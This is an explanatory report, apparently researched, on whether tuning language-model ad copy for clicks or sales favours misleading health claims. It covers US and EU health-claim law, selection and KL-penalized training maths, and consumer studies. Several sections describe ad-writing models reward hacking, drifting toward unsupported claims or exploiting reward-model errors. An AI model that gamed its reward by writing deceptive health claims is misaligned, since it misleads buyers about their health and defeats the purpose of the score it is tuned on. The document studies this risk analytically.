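# Does optimizing machine-written advertising for clicks and sales favour misleading health claims?

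## How ads are written and tuned by machine, and what makes a health claim misleading

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of the ad copy (the words of an advertisement) that people used to write. An advertiser can ask a model for dozens of versions of an ad, run several at once, and use the advertising platform's counts to see which ones get clicks and which lead to sales. The advertiser uses these results to choose what to run next, keeping the versions that sell, and some companies also train their models on them. Optimization here means changing the text in any way to get more clicks or sales.

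Health products raise a particular worry because ads that promise more may also sell more. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on real sales of health products and then checked its claims against the medical evidence. The answer therefore has to come from theory, studies of buyers, companies' reports on their own systems, training experiments and investigations of online ads. Understanding this evidence requires knowing how ads are made and when a health claim is legally misleading.

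### From the brief to the sales count

In an invented example, a company sells a magnesium capsule. Its marketing manager writes a short brief with the product's name, dose and price, and a link to the landing page, the web page people reach when they click the ad. A language model returns thirty variants of the ad. Three of them read "contains 200 mg of magnesium", "supports restful sleep" and "ends insomnia in seven nights".

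How far a variant can stray from the brief depends on how the system generates text. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) reviews about a decade of research on such systems. The oldest fill slots in sentences a person wrote beforehand. Others copy whole sentences from the landing page. Newer ones use neural networks to compose new sentences, which can contain statements that nobody supplied; one team in the review found such statements in roughly 5 to 10% of generated texts. A factual claim with no basis in the information the model received is a fabrication. A claim can be false without being fabricated, though. If the capsule's landing page already contains a promise to end insomnia, a model that repeats it has fabricated nothing, but the ad is still misleading. Researchers who score ads only against the landing page would miss the false claim.

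The manager goes through the thirty drafts and keeps perhaps five. In a large company this step can involve consumer research, scientists and lawyers. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a tool that staff at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed with a University of Cincinnati researcher. Traditionally, staff draft claims, test their appeal on consumers, and after a few rounds pass the most appealing ones on for scientific support and legal approval. Claim Advisor speeds up the early steps. One language model drafts the claims. A smaller model, which the developers trained further on 100,316 examples from past consumer tests, simulates a buyer by picking the best and worst of five claims at a time. Real consumers then do the same exercise.

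Liang and colleagues ran three rounds of consumer tests with 30 claims each. Human experts wrote the first set, and 20% of those claims were highly appealing, compared with 33% and then 100% in the two machine-drafted sets. The 100% figure may overstate the improvement. Consumers in these tests choose the best claim from a small set, so each claim is scored against others in the same round, and thirty near-identical claims could all score near the average and pass a cutoff set below it. Liang and colleagues did notice that heavy instruction made the drafts repetitive. The order of the steps also matters for honesty, because consumer appeal decides which new claims reach the scientists and lawyers who review them.

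The surviving ads go to a platform such as Google Ads. For a search ad, the advertiser bids on keywords, and when somebody's query matches one, the platform selects an ad to show through bidding. Suppose the platform shows "supports restful sleep" 10,000 times, 150 people click, and 6 of them buy. The click-through rate (CTR), clicks divided by showings, is 1.5%. A conversion is the action the advertiser wants after the click, usually a purchase or sign-up. The click-through conversion rate (CTCVR), the share of showings that lead to both a click and a conversion, is 0.06%. An ad can have a higher CTR than another but a lower CTCVR. With the same number of showings, "Ends insomnia in seven nights" might draw 300 clicks but only 5 purchases if the landing page makes more modest claims.

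The manager reads the counts, drops the weak ads and asks the model for more like the strong ones. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. People lose interest when they see the same ad repeatedly. Advertisers call this ad fatigue, and Murakami and colleagues give it as a reason advertisers want varied text.

### Choosing, training and prompting

Clicks and sales can affect the text at different points in the cycle. The simplest method is to choose among finished variants. The advertiser runs an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns people (or, in some studies, advertisers) to different versions and compares the results, and keeps the winner. The model doesn't change. Repeated choosing still makes the features of high-scoring texts more common, an effect called selection pressure, and the manager need not know which feature made an ad win. But testing can only promote what is already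 in the drafts, so if none of the thirty mentions insomnia, testing won't add it to the campaign.

Training an ad-writing model on past results changes what it writes. Real clicks come in too slowly to score every sentence the model tries during training, so developers often first build a second model, called a reward model, to predict an ad's click-through rate (CTR). The ad-writing model produces text, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the ad-writing model to make high-scoring wording more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and Murakami and colleagues credit a 2019 system by Hughes and colleagues with pioneering it for ads. Other teams did without a reward model. One used online A/B tests to pair high-CTR ads with low-CTR ones and trained its model to favour the wording of the high-CTR ads. Another collected pairs of ads whose CTRs differed by more than 10% and trained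 a model to rewrite the weaker ad into the stronger one. Meta's AdLlama is a recent commercial model trained on click data.

The same review describes a 2021 study in which Wang and colleagues added a term to the reward that discouraged attractive phrases without support in the source material, such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without that term, the percentage of texts with unsupported claims rose significantly. This suggests that a model trained to write ads tends to make more unsupported claims unless the training discourages them. The result does not show how often the model made such claims before the training, and the example phrases are not health claims.

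AI researchers would call that drift reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose the score stands for. Whether an ad counts as reward hacking depends on whose purpose is meant. An ad that attracts curious clicks but no buyers counts even if the purpose is the seller's. An ad that sells a lot of a false cure serves the seller's interest in revenue, at least until there are refunds or a lawsuit, so it counts only if the purpose of a sale includes the buyer getting what the ad promised.

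The manager can also ask in the prompt for the copy that will sell the most capsules, without supplying any data. The model then draws on patterns of persuasive writing in its original training text. Companies also combine the methods. Liang and colleagues created 300 worked examples from past consumer tests for use in Claim Advisor's prompts. Some of these pair the claims that ranked second to sixth in a test with the claim that beat them. Past results thus influence what the drafting model writes without changing its parameters.

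### When a health claim misleads under US law

The *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) explains how staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator of advertising, apply the law to health products. An ad must be truthful and not misleading, and the advertiser must have adequate evidence, legally called substantiation, for every objective claim before the ad runs. An ad is deceptive if it contains a misstatement or omission that matters to buyers and is likely to mislead people acting reasonably.

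FTC staff first identify an ad's "net impression", which includes the product name, pictures and charts as well as the text. They hold the advertiser as responsible for implied claims as for express ones. In one of their examples, an ad for a herbal supplement called "Cold Away" refers to a healthy nose and throat in winter and shows people sneezing. The text never promises to prevent colds, but the FTC would still treat the ad as claiming that the supplement prevents them. If an ad has more than one reasonable reading, the advertiser needs evidence for each. A disclaimer fails if a significant minority of consumers still come away with the false impression. According to the law firm King & Spalding's commentary *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, the FTC has in practice found 10% to 22% of consumers to be enough.

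Hedging does little to make an ad lawful, even if a model hedges every sentence. FTC staff regard "may" and "helps" as inadequate qualifiers, and they expect consumers to take "promising" or "preliminary" as praise. The test is what consumers understand the ad to mean, so it doesn't matter what the advertiser intended or whether a copywriter or a machine wrote the words.

The FTC requires advertisers to support claims about health benefits with "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that experts in the relevant field have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. There must be enough good-quality research to show that the claim is true in light of everything else known on the subject. The FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials in humans, which assign people by chance to the product or a comparison such as a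 placebo. Ideally, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is in which group. The product group must do better than the comparison group by a margin that is statistically significant and large enough to matter for health. Animal and test-tube studies are not enough without human trials to confirm them, and customer testimonials are never enough. The dose, formulation, type of participants and outcome studied must also match what the advertiser is selling and promising.

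Under these rules, a claim can be unlawful even if it turns out to be true, because the advertiser must have evidence for it when the ad runs. A misleading health claim is therefore a stated or implied health benefit that is likely to deceive buyers and is either false or unsupported by the evidence the law requires. Counting such claims requires checking the research behind the product as well as the ad copy, and sometimes the pictures too.

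How much evidence the FTC can demand is in dispute. Its guidance does not have the force of law, and Kelley Drye, another law firm, accuses the agency in *Misguided* of pushing a once flexible standard toward the one for drugs. Xlear, which sells a sinus product, asked a court to declare that the FTC Act does not require companies to substantiate their claims, or at least does not require randomized trials. A federal judge in Utah dismissed the case as premature without ruling on that argument, according to Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed*. They expect the argument to return when another company defends itself against the FTC. Meanwhile, the agency continues to bring enforcement actions. In July 2026 it finalized a $750,000 order over supplements advertised as making children taller, according to Stern (2026)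 in *FTC finalizes TruHeight order over supplement growth claims*.

### Normal function, disease and the European list

A different agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is mainly responsible for labels, and its rules for them depend on the type of claim. A structure/function claim, such as "supports the immune system", describes an effect on the normal structure or working of the body. A disease claim is a claim to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) gives ten criteria for telling them apart, many of which depend on context. An ad can make a disease claim without naming a disease, by describing its characteristic symptoms or through a product name like "CircuCure".

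A seller may put a structure/function claim on a supplement without approval. According to the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, the seller needs substantiation, must notify the agency no later than 30 days after marketing the product with the claim, and must print a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim. The FDA's *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025) relaxed only the rule that the disclaimer appear on every label panel with such a claim. A disease claim requires FDA review in advance, and a supplement that carries one without authorization is regulated as a drug.

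The FTC applies the same two steps to every health-related claim in advertising and does not use these categories. An otherwise deceptive ad is still deceptive if it carries the FDA disclaimer. A website that sells the capsule can count as both labeling and advertising, in which case both agencies' rules apply.

The term "health claim" has a narrower meaning in US food law than in EU law. In the US, it means a claim that links a nutrient to a disease, such as calcium to osteoporosis (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) applies the term to any statement or suggestion that a food or one of its constituents has a relationship to health. Article 10 prohibits these claims unless they are on a list of authorized ones, and even a vague reference to well-being needs a listed claim beside it. The EU has authorized ten claims for magnesium,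 including one about reducing tiredness and fatigue and another about normal psychological function, but none mentions sleep. Melatonin has an authorized claim that it reduces the time taken to fall asleep, for products with 1 mg per portion.

### What each magnesium ad would need

An advertiser needs a laboratory analysis of the capsules to support the claim "Contains 200 mg of magnesium." The FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* defines a nutrient content claim as one that characterizes the level of a nutrient, such as "high in magnesium." Stating only the amount is a weaker claim, but it can still mislead. Readers may think one capsule contains 200 mg when it takes two, or the 200 mg may be the weight of a magnesium compound, only part of which is magnesium. Stern (2026), in *Airborne lawsuit tests front-of-pack dosage claims*, reports on a proposed suit over similarly plain statements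 about vitamin C. If an ad also shows a sleeping woman and the name "DeepNight" next to the figure, the net impression becomes a claim about sleep.

"Supports restful sleep" needs human trials, and the word "supports" does not reduce the evidence the FTC requires. The agency is stricter about benefits that buyers cannot easily judge for themselves, such as better sleep, which varies from night to night and responds to expectation. The company would want at least one well-run randomized trial in which people took a comparable form of magnesium at about 200 mg and slept measurably and noticeably better than people on placebo. It would also have to take account of trials that found no benefit. It matters, too, who took part in the trials. In an FTC example, a supplement relieves fatigue caused by a mineral deficiency, but fewer than 2% of the people who see the ad have the deficiency, so the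 advertiser has to limit the claim to them. If magnesium helped only people who lacked it, the sleep ad would need the same limit. On a label, the wording is a structure/function claim so long as the context concerns ordinary sleep. The FDA treats insomnia as a disease and warns that a product name such as "Soothing Sleep" could count as a claim to treat it, unless the label makes clear that it means something like occasional sleeplessness. In the European Union, the ad is unlawful until the claim is authorized, whatever the trials show.

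"Ends insomnia in seven nights" is a disease claim, so on a US supplement label it would need the FDA's prior approval. To use it in advertising, the seller would need evidence for each part of the claim. The evidence would have to come from people with insomnia. "Ends" means that the condition goes away, so a modest improvement over placebo would not be enough, and a trial that stopped after a week could not show that the insomnia stayed away. "Seven nights" would also have to hold for typical buyers. Customer testimonials would not be sufficient evidence. In a nearly identical example in the FTC's guidance, users of a phone app report that their insomnia vanished in less than a week, and their reports do not count as substantiation.

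### Measuring the effect of optimization

A model may write a misleading claim such as "ends insomnia in seven nights" before any optimization, so finding that line in a campaign does not show that optimization caused it. Testing for an effect requires comparing the share of misleading claims in optimized ads with the share in ads the same model writes without optimization. Both sets of ads need the same product, the same brief and the same standard of evidence.

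The share also depends on whether one counts drafts or showings. Let *m* be 1 for a misleading ad and 0 for any other, and let *n* be the number of times the platform shows it. The share that the public meets is then

Σ(*n* × *m*) / Σ*n*.

Suppose three of the thirty magnesium drafts are misleading. If all thirty run equally often, 10% of the ads shown are misleading. If those three sell well and the advertiser shows them more often, that share could rise to 40%, even though the model and its drafts haven't changed. Training changes the drafts themselves, and might raise the number of misleading ones from three in thirty to six. Prompting also changes the drafts, but the baseline is less clear, since even a neutral request for an ad is a request for something that sells.

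Publishing more ads can increase the number of misleading ones even if a company never uses sales figures to tune them. If 10% of its ads are misleading and it uses a model to publish ten times as many, with that share unchanged, it publishes ten times as many misleading ads.

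## Why choosing ads by clicks or sales can favour false claims

Choosing ads by clicks or sales makes misleading ads more common if they get more clicks or sales than truthful ones, and rarer if they get fewer.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a fraction *p* of an advertiser's showings go to misleading ads, and each of those showings draws *w* times the response of a truthful one. After every round, the advertiser divides the next round's showings among the ads in proportion to the response they drew. The new fraction of misleading showings is

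*p*′ = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of misleading to truthful showings. Each round multiplies the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) by *w*. A share of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. With *w* = 1.1, ten rounds multiply those odds by about 2.6, which raises the share to about 12%. After fifty rounds, the share reaches 86%. With *w* = 0.9, ten rounds cut the share from 5% to about 1.8%.

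Real campaigns are less regular than the formula. If a manager keeps only the top few ads, the odds change faster. The value of *w* can also change from round to round as people tire of an ad, in which case the odds are multiplied by the product of each round's value.

The formula does not determine whether *w* is above or below 1. There is some reason to expect the best-selling ad to be misleading, because an advertiser willing to say anything can choose from false claims as well as truthful ones. But the average misleading ad may still sell poorly, because many false claims are too implausible to sell anything. *False Advertising* (Rhodes and Wilson, 2017) cites several studies in which false claims raised demand, but whether they do so for a given health product has to be measured.

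### Training with a penalty for drift

Training an ad-writing model on a score follows a similar rule. Developers usually reward the model for high-scoring text and penalize it for drifting from the original model. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. The training then tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence,

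where β sets the weight of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible solution gives each text the probability

original probability × exp(reward/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and researchers in control theory and language-model training arrived at it separately, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). It applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, and it would apply equally to a predicted click-through rate (CTR).

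If every misleading ad scores 1 point higher than every truthful one, training to this optimum multiplies the odds of a misleading ad by exp(1/β). If 5% of the model's ads were misleading before training, the share would rise to about 12.5% at β = 1, 28% at β = 0.5 and more than 99% at β = 0.1. If misleading ads instead score 1 point lower, their share at β = 1 falls to about 1.9%.

If the reward is the natural logarithm of an ad's response rate, training multiplies the odds by *w* raised to the power 1/β. Training at β = 0.1 therefore has the same effect as ten rounds of proportional selection.

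The penalty keeps the model's writing close to what it was before optimization, including its share of misleading claims, regardless of whether the claims are true. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. If one text scores highest, the model would write that same ad every time, whether or not it is misleading. Actual training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which optimization pushes a model but does not predict what a particular system will write.

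### How noise slows selection

Both calculations assume that the advertiser knows each ad's response rate. In practice, chance hides small differences. Telling a CTR of 3.0% from one of 3.3%, a 10% advantage, takes about 53,000 showings of each ad. Sales are much rarer than clicks, so detecting the same 10% advantage between click-through conversion rates (CTCVRs) of 0.06% and 0.066% takes about 2.7 million showings of each ad. These figures come from the usual formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

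Many small sellers will never have that much traffic, but they can still act on weak evidence. An advertiser who shows each ad 1,000 times and keeps the best performer will pick the 3.3% ad about 65% of the time. Selection is slower than it would be with perfect information, but it still favours that ad. A company that trains a reward model on many advertisers' results could also detect an advantage that no single advertiser could detect alone.

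### Why health products are a hard case

Choosing ads by clicks or sales would do less harm if buyers could tell a false claim from a true one after trying the product. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge them. Shoppers can inspect clothes before they pay, and they find out what a wine is like by drinking it. A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot reliably judge even after using it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), according to *The Economics of Credence Goods* by Dulleck and colleagues. Darby and Karni were concerned with sellers who both diagnose a problem and supply the remedy, as a garage does. An advertiser does much the same by telling tired readers they lack magnesium and then offering them a capsule.

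People tend to buy a sleep aid after unusually bad nights, and the nights that follow would probably be better anyway. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* lists this effect, known as regression to the mean, as one reason people wrongly believe a treatment works, along with placebo effects, natural recovery and the habit of noticing what they expected to see. Buyers then act on this mistaken belief. In the survey study *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (2024), people given medical scenarios were much more inclined to continue a treatment if some improvement had followed it, even though the treatment had not necessarily caused it.

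A treatment that works no better than a placebo can still sell well. Between 1985 and 1990, Pantron sold $100 million worth of the "Helsinki Formula", a shampoo and conditioner for baldness, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. In the most important trial described in *Federal Trade Commission v. Pantron I Corporation* (1994), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, 68 men used one of the supposed active ingredients and 73 used a placebo. Nearly a quarter of the men in each group reported new hair, and the groups' results did not differ significantly. Pantron's statistician objected that the trial was too small. But the company's own studies had no placebo group, and the court accepted the medical consensus that the product had no effect beyond placebo.

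Even so, more than half of the company's orders came from repeat buyers, and fewer than 3% of customers used its money-back guarantee. A company that tuned its ads on those figures would have found no sign of a problem. The court concluded that consumers "simply cannot tell" whether such products work, partly because hair loss naturally speeds up and slows down.

Another appeals court was less sure that a placebo effect is worthless to buyers. *Federal Trade Commission v. QT, Inc.* (2008) concerned a $200 bracelet sold as a cure for chronic pain. In one study, "active" and "inactive" bracelets reduced reported pain by the same modest amount. The judges accepted that a placebo effect might make a vague promise of pain relief true, but ruled that it could not excuse the sellers' more specific falsehoods. They reasoned that such falsehoods lead buyers to pay too much and steer some away from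 cheaper treatments that work better.

Harm of that kind may not show up for a long time. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009) note in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* that some traditional remedies contain heavy metals, and that even a non-toxic remedy can hurt people who put off effective treatment to use it. The seller's figures include the purchase at once, but they never include an illness diagnosed two years later.

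### Repeat purchases, refunds and reputation

Even without a regulator, a seller may have reasons to be honest. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) studies a market in which a seller who delivers less than promised loses all future sales, because buyers tell one another. Honesty pays only if those sales are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5% per period, a seller who can earn $1 per period indefinitely by staying honest will resist any one-time gain below $21. If competition has already pushed prices down to cost, the seller has no future profit to lose and will cheat.

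The model assumes that buyers know who sold them the product, that a seller who cheats cannot return to the same industry under a new name, and that buyers learn the product's quality after buying it. The first two assumptions may not hold for online supplements, because a seller can open a new shop under a new brand. The third does not hold for credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after purchase, so they have nothing reliable to tell others.

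People's accounts of a treatment may be misleading. *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation* (de Barra, Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) compared Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet book with clinical trial results. After about six months on the diet, 93% of reviewers (64 of 69) reported losing at least 10 kg, but only 27% of participants in one trial (19 of 71) lost that much. Fake reviews probably do not explain the difference, because the reviews were too favourable by a similar amount in every period from 1996 to 2012. De Barra and colleagues think that people with good results are more inclined to write reviews. In their experiments, people were more likely to choose a diet after seeing typical Amazon reviews of it than after seeing reviews edited to match its real effects.

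Refunds do little to offset the sales advantage of misleading ads if few people ask for them. An expert witness in the Pantron case explained that unhappy customers may not ask for a refund because it isn't worth the trouble, they feel guilty about having fallen for the ad, or they blame themselves for not following the instructions. Suppose 3% of buyers who respond to misleading ads get refunds, and no buyers who respond to other ads do. Refunds would then reduce a 10% sales advantage for misleading ads to about 7%. Sellers can also make refunds harder to get. The bracelet's infomercials advertised a 30-day return period, but people who ordered on the website got only 10 days.

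### Sceptical buyers and fines

Buyers who expect some ads to be false can discount what they read. Rhodes and Wilson model this with a single seller that knows whether its product is good or bad. A regulator announces a penalty for false claims, the seller sets a price and makes a claim, and buyers then decide whether to buy. They can't check the claim, but they know the penalty and can work out how often a seller with a bad product would lie.

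If the penalty is small, a seller with a bad product always lies, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. If the penalty is large enough, the seller never lies, and buyers believe every claim. In between, the seller lies just often enough that the extra profit from a partly believed claim equals the penalty. In one of Rhodes and Wilson's examples, half of products are good. A good product is worth 1.5 to buyers and a bad one 0, plus, in both cases, an amount between 0 and 1 that depends on personal taste. Their formulas imply that the seller of a bad product always lies if the penalty is below about 0.52 and never lies if it is above 1.25. At a penalty of 0.75, the seller lies half the time, and buyers who see a claim of high quality give it a two-thirds chance of being true.

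Buyers in this example are best off at 0.75. Because they doubt the seller's claims, it has to charge less for anything it advertises as good, and their total benefit is 30% higher than if nobody lied. Rhodes and Wilson do not recommend tolerating false claims in general. If the bad product is particularly damaging or unsafe, buyers do best when the penalty is high enough to stop the lying. That exception would cover many health products, including some that are harmless in themselves but keep people from effective treatment.

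The expected penalty in the model is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. A seller with a 1% chance of being ordered to pay $750,000, the amount in the TruHeight case, faces an expected penalty of only $7,500. Rhodes and Wilson also describe earlier models in which buyers believe every claim. In those models, false advertising raises profits and leaves buyers worse off.

Scepticism could also limit selection. The more ads promise to end insomnia, the less readers will believe the next one, so *w* should fall as false claims spread. Selection would stop once *w* reached 1, possibly with many misleading ads still running. However, one advertiser's ads are a small part of what people see, and the advertiser keeps the extra sales while every seller shares the distrust its ads create. Klein and Leffler make a similar point about firms whose products buyers cannot tell apart.

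How a regulator enforces the rules can affect how vague claims are, as well as how false. *Vague lies and lax standards of proof* (Drugov and Troya-Martinez, 2018) models a seller who advises buyers and risks a fine for misleading them. In the model, the advice becomes more biased and less precise when the authority must meet a stricter standard of proof or when more buyers are credulous. A change from "ends insomnia in seven nights" to "supports restful sleep" is therefore not by itself evidence that a seller has become more honest.

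### Clicks, first purchases and long-run value

What the advertiser counts determines which of these checks can affect the ads. In the magnesium example, "supports restful sleep" drew 150 clicks and 6 purchases, while "ends insomnia in seven nights" drew 300 clicks and 5 purchases from the same number of showings. Assuming the company has good trials behind the first claim, the misleading ad has *w* = 2 measured by clicks and *w* = 0.83 measured by first purchases. If these ratios were exact and held for ten rounds, selecting on clicks would raise the share of misleading ads from 5% to 98%, while selecting on purchases would lower it to 0.8%.

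Clicks are still easier to optimize for, because they come sooner and in larger numbers. Choosing ads by purchases avoids favouring the false claim here only because the landing page disappoints people who came for a cure. If the company put the insomnia promise on that page too, more of the 300 visitors might buy, and choosing by purchases could also favour the false claim.

Long-run customer value is the profit from a customer over months or years, after refunds. It is the only one of the three targets that includes repeat purchases, and it should work against false claims for products that buyers can judge by using them, such as wine. Even this target has problems with health products. In Tanaka and colleagues' mathematical model, people who are ill pick up remedies by seeing others use them. People abandon ineffective remedies sooner, but an ineffective remedy can still spread faster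 than an effective one because its users stay ill longer and so spend more time using it in view of others. Effective remedies tend to spread faster if the illness keeps coming back or if people go on displaying the remedy after they recover.

A seller's income could follow a similar pattern. A customer whose insomnia ends may stop buying, while one who still sleeps badly but believes the capsules help may keep ordering. Some false claims are designed to bring customers back. The bracelet's sellers told buyers that its effect wore off after a year or two, though they knew its properties did not change. Tuning an ad-writing system for long-run customer value could favour a claim like that more than tuning it for first purchases would.

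### Where the comparison with reward hacking breaks down

Korbak and colleagues point out that a reward model is always a proxy for what people want, and that a language model trained against it can exploit its errors. Suppose a reward model overrates the word "cure", so the ad-writing model puts it in every ad, and the ads don't sell. This is ordinary reward hacking, and because the seller loses money, they have a strong reason to fix the reward model, for example by collecting more sales data. Meta encountered over-optimization in its work on ad text.

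If "ends insomnia in seven nights" does sell and the seller wants only sales, a reward model that scores the claim highly is accurate. More data would make the problem worse by helping the model predict more accurately which false promises sell. Solving it requires changing what the seller gains from a false claim or preventing the system from making one, rather than improving the measurement.

Many sellers fall between these cases, because they want sales but also want to avoid penalties. Sales counts don't include penalties, which can take years to arrive. The FTC sued Pantron in November 1988, and the appeals court did not rule until 1994. If the penalty would outweigh the profit, a false claim that raises this month's sales is reward hacking, because it works against the seller's interests. But penalties are not always large enough to stop a seller. In the bracelet case, the court ordered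 the sellers to give up about $16 million in profits and stop making most of their old claims. The business was still so profitable that they carried on, using testimonials and vaguer statements.

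## Studies of how people respond to exaggerated claims and machine-written ads

Whether choosing ads by their results favours misleading health claims depends on *w*, the response to a misleading ad divided by the response to a truthful one. The most reliable way to measure *w* would be to show similar people truthful and misleading ads for the same product and count the purchases. That would deceive people about their health, so economists have mostly studied what happened to sales when the FTC made companies drop a claim.

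### Sales after companies dropped false claims

Rao and Wang (2015), in *Demand for "Healthy" Products*, studied four well-known US products whose makers agreed to stop making health claims the FTC had challenged. They used the purchase records of 40,000 to 60,000 households to estimate each product's revenue in the month of the FTC order and four months later. The percentages below give the fall in revenue as a share of the product's average monthly revenue.

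| Product | Claim | FTC order | Fall in monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted Mini-Wheats cereal | Improves children's attentiveness by nearly 20% | April 2009 | $3.51 million (28%) |
| Activia yogurt | Relieves irregularity | December 2010 | $3.82 million (12%) |
| DanActive yogurt drink | Helps people avoid colds and flu | December 2010 | $0.40 million (16%) |
| Airborne supplement | Nips most colds in the bud | August 2008 | $3.63 million (67%) |

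The falls in sales remained after Rao and Wang accounted for prices, advertising and competing brands. Sales of similar products that buyers were unlikely to switch to, such as Quaker Oats for the cereal, did not drop significantly. The companies also kept advertising, replacing the false ads with others. If losing the claim explains the whole fall, the products sold between 1.1 and 3 times as much with the claim as without it.

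That range probably overstates the value of the claims. Six news services reported the Mini-Wheats order on the day the FTC announced it, so some customers may have left because they learned the company had misled them. An advertiser whose false claim goes unnoticed doesn't lose those customers. The Activia figure is also doubtful because sales of its rival Yoplait fell even more steeply. Rao and Wang suggest that the bad publicity spread to Yoplait, but something else may have hurt both brands.

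The best evidence on Mini-Wheats comes from before the order. Kellogg's began making the attentiveness claim in January 2008 without changing the cereal. Over the next 15 months, the product's market share rose by about 0.12 percentage points a month, while Quaker Oats' share did not rise. After the order, Mini-Wheats declined most among households that had never bought it before the claim appeared, and in parts of the country where the false ads had run most. The other three products showed no significant link between local advertising and the size of the decline.

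Activia, DanActive and Airborne attracted fewer new customers around the time of the orders, while their existing customers were more likely to stay. An online advertiser who counts first purchases is mostly counting new customers, the group that false claims seem to influence most. The claims could also be profitable. Rao and Wang estimate that the attentiveness claim earned Kellogg's $105 million in revenue, assuming it caused the entire temporary rise in market share. Kellogg's later settled a class-action lawsuit over the claim for $4 million.

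Rao and Wang studied household brands in ordinary shops and deliberately left out products sold only online, which Rao covered in later work. In 2011 the FTC shut down websites, run by ten companies, that posed as news outlets and promoted products such as acai berry "cleanses" and teeth whiteners. On one of them, an invented reporter claimed to have lost 25 pounds in four weeks. The sites selling the products stayed open, so Rao (2018), in *Deceptive Claims using Fake News Advertising*, could compare interest in them before and after the shutdown. Chicago Booth Review's *When Marketers Fudge Facts, Consumers Are Taken In* reports that visits to the product sites fell by 6% to 15% in her browsing data on 100,000 people.

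Closing an honest advertising channel would also reduce visits, so the fall in visits alone doesn't show that the fake news worked better than truthful ads would have. Visits through regular online ads rose after the shutdown, which suggests that some people were looking for such products anyway. But Rao said in an interview in *Is Acai Your Next Miracle Weight-Loss Berry?* (Nguyen and Bhattacharjya, 2022) that the regular ads brought in far fewer new visitors than the fake news had. This is closer to the comparison that *w* requires, although the regular ads may have been misleading too, and the fake stories gained credibility by looking like journalism as well as making bigger promises.

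### When exaggeration fails

The largest study of weight-loss products found no evidence that false promises increase sales, although this is the category where one might most expect them to. In *The Effect of Deceptive Advertising on Consumption of the Advertised Good*, Cawley, Eisenberg and Avery (2013) used survey data from 2000 to 2007 on about 59,000 women and 47,000 men. The survey recorded which magazines people read and which television programmes they watched. To estimate how many ads for over-the-counter weight-loss products each person could have seen, Cawley and colleagues matched these answers to the ads that ran in those magazines and programmes.

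Researchers studying magazine and television ads for weight-loss products counted an ad as deceptive if it made any of seven claims that the FTC considers scientifically impossible, such as substantial weight loss no matter how much the buyer eats. About 40% of the magazine ads and 25% of the television ads made at least one of these claims. People who were exposed to more of the deceptive ads were no more likely to use a weight-loss product, and neither were people who were exposed to more of the other ads.

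This result is compatible with a *w* above 1. A seller cares about sales of its own brand, and a false claim can take customers from a rival without persuading anyone new to try a diet pill. Cawley and colleagues think this happened, reasoning that companies wouldn't keep paying for ads that did nothing. They couldn't check because the survey didn't ask which brand people used.

Women exposed to more deceptive statements were also more likely to diet and exercise. For every ten extra statements on television, the share of women dieting was 0.3 percentage points higher. Cawley and colleagues suggest that some women recognised the promises as too good to be true and turned to methods that work. Men showed the opposite pattern: the share dieting was 0.45 percentage points lower for every ten statements.

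These estimates are fragile. In an earlier version of the paper from the same year, Cawley, Avery and Eisenberg (2013) reported that deceptive ads were associated with lower use of weight-loss products among women and higher use among men. Neither result appears in the later version. The study's definition of deception also covers only the most blatant claims. An ad promising "clinically proven" weight loss based on one poor trial would have counted as non-deceptive. The study therefore compares impossible promises with all other claims, including many that are misleading but more believable. If buyers reject the impossible promises, selecting ads for clicks and sales would favour false claims that are easier to believe.

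The market has also changed since these studies. According to *The Hundred Years War* (2026), a Food and Drug Law Institute article on weight-loss fraud, effective GLP-1 prescription drugs such as Wegovy may draw customers away from dubious products. But not everyone can afford them, older ingredients such as green tea extract are still on sale, and companies now market supplements as "GLP-1 enhancers".

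### Clicks on exaggerated headlines

Evidence on clicks comes mainly from news headlines. Testing several headlines for one article is much like testing several ads for one landing page. The website Upworthy ran such tests and later released the results. According to *TEA-Time* (2026), the archive contains 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015, in which Upworthy assigned visitors to a headline and image more than 538 million times. But the archive's maintainers estimate that in roughly 22% of the tests, a technical fault showed everyone the same version for a time instead of assigning visitors at random.

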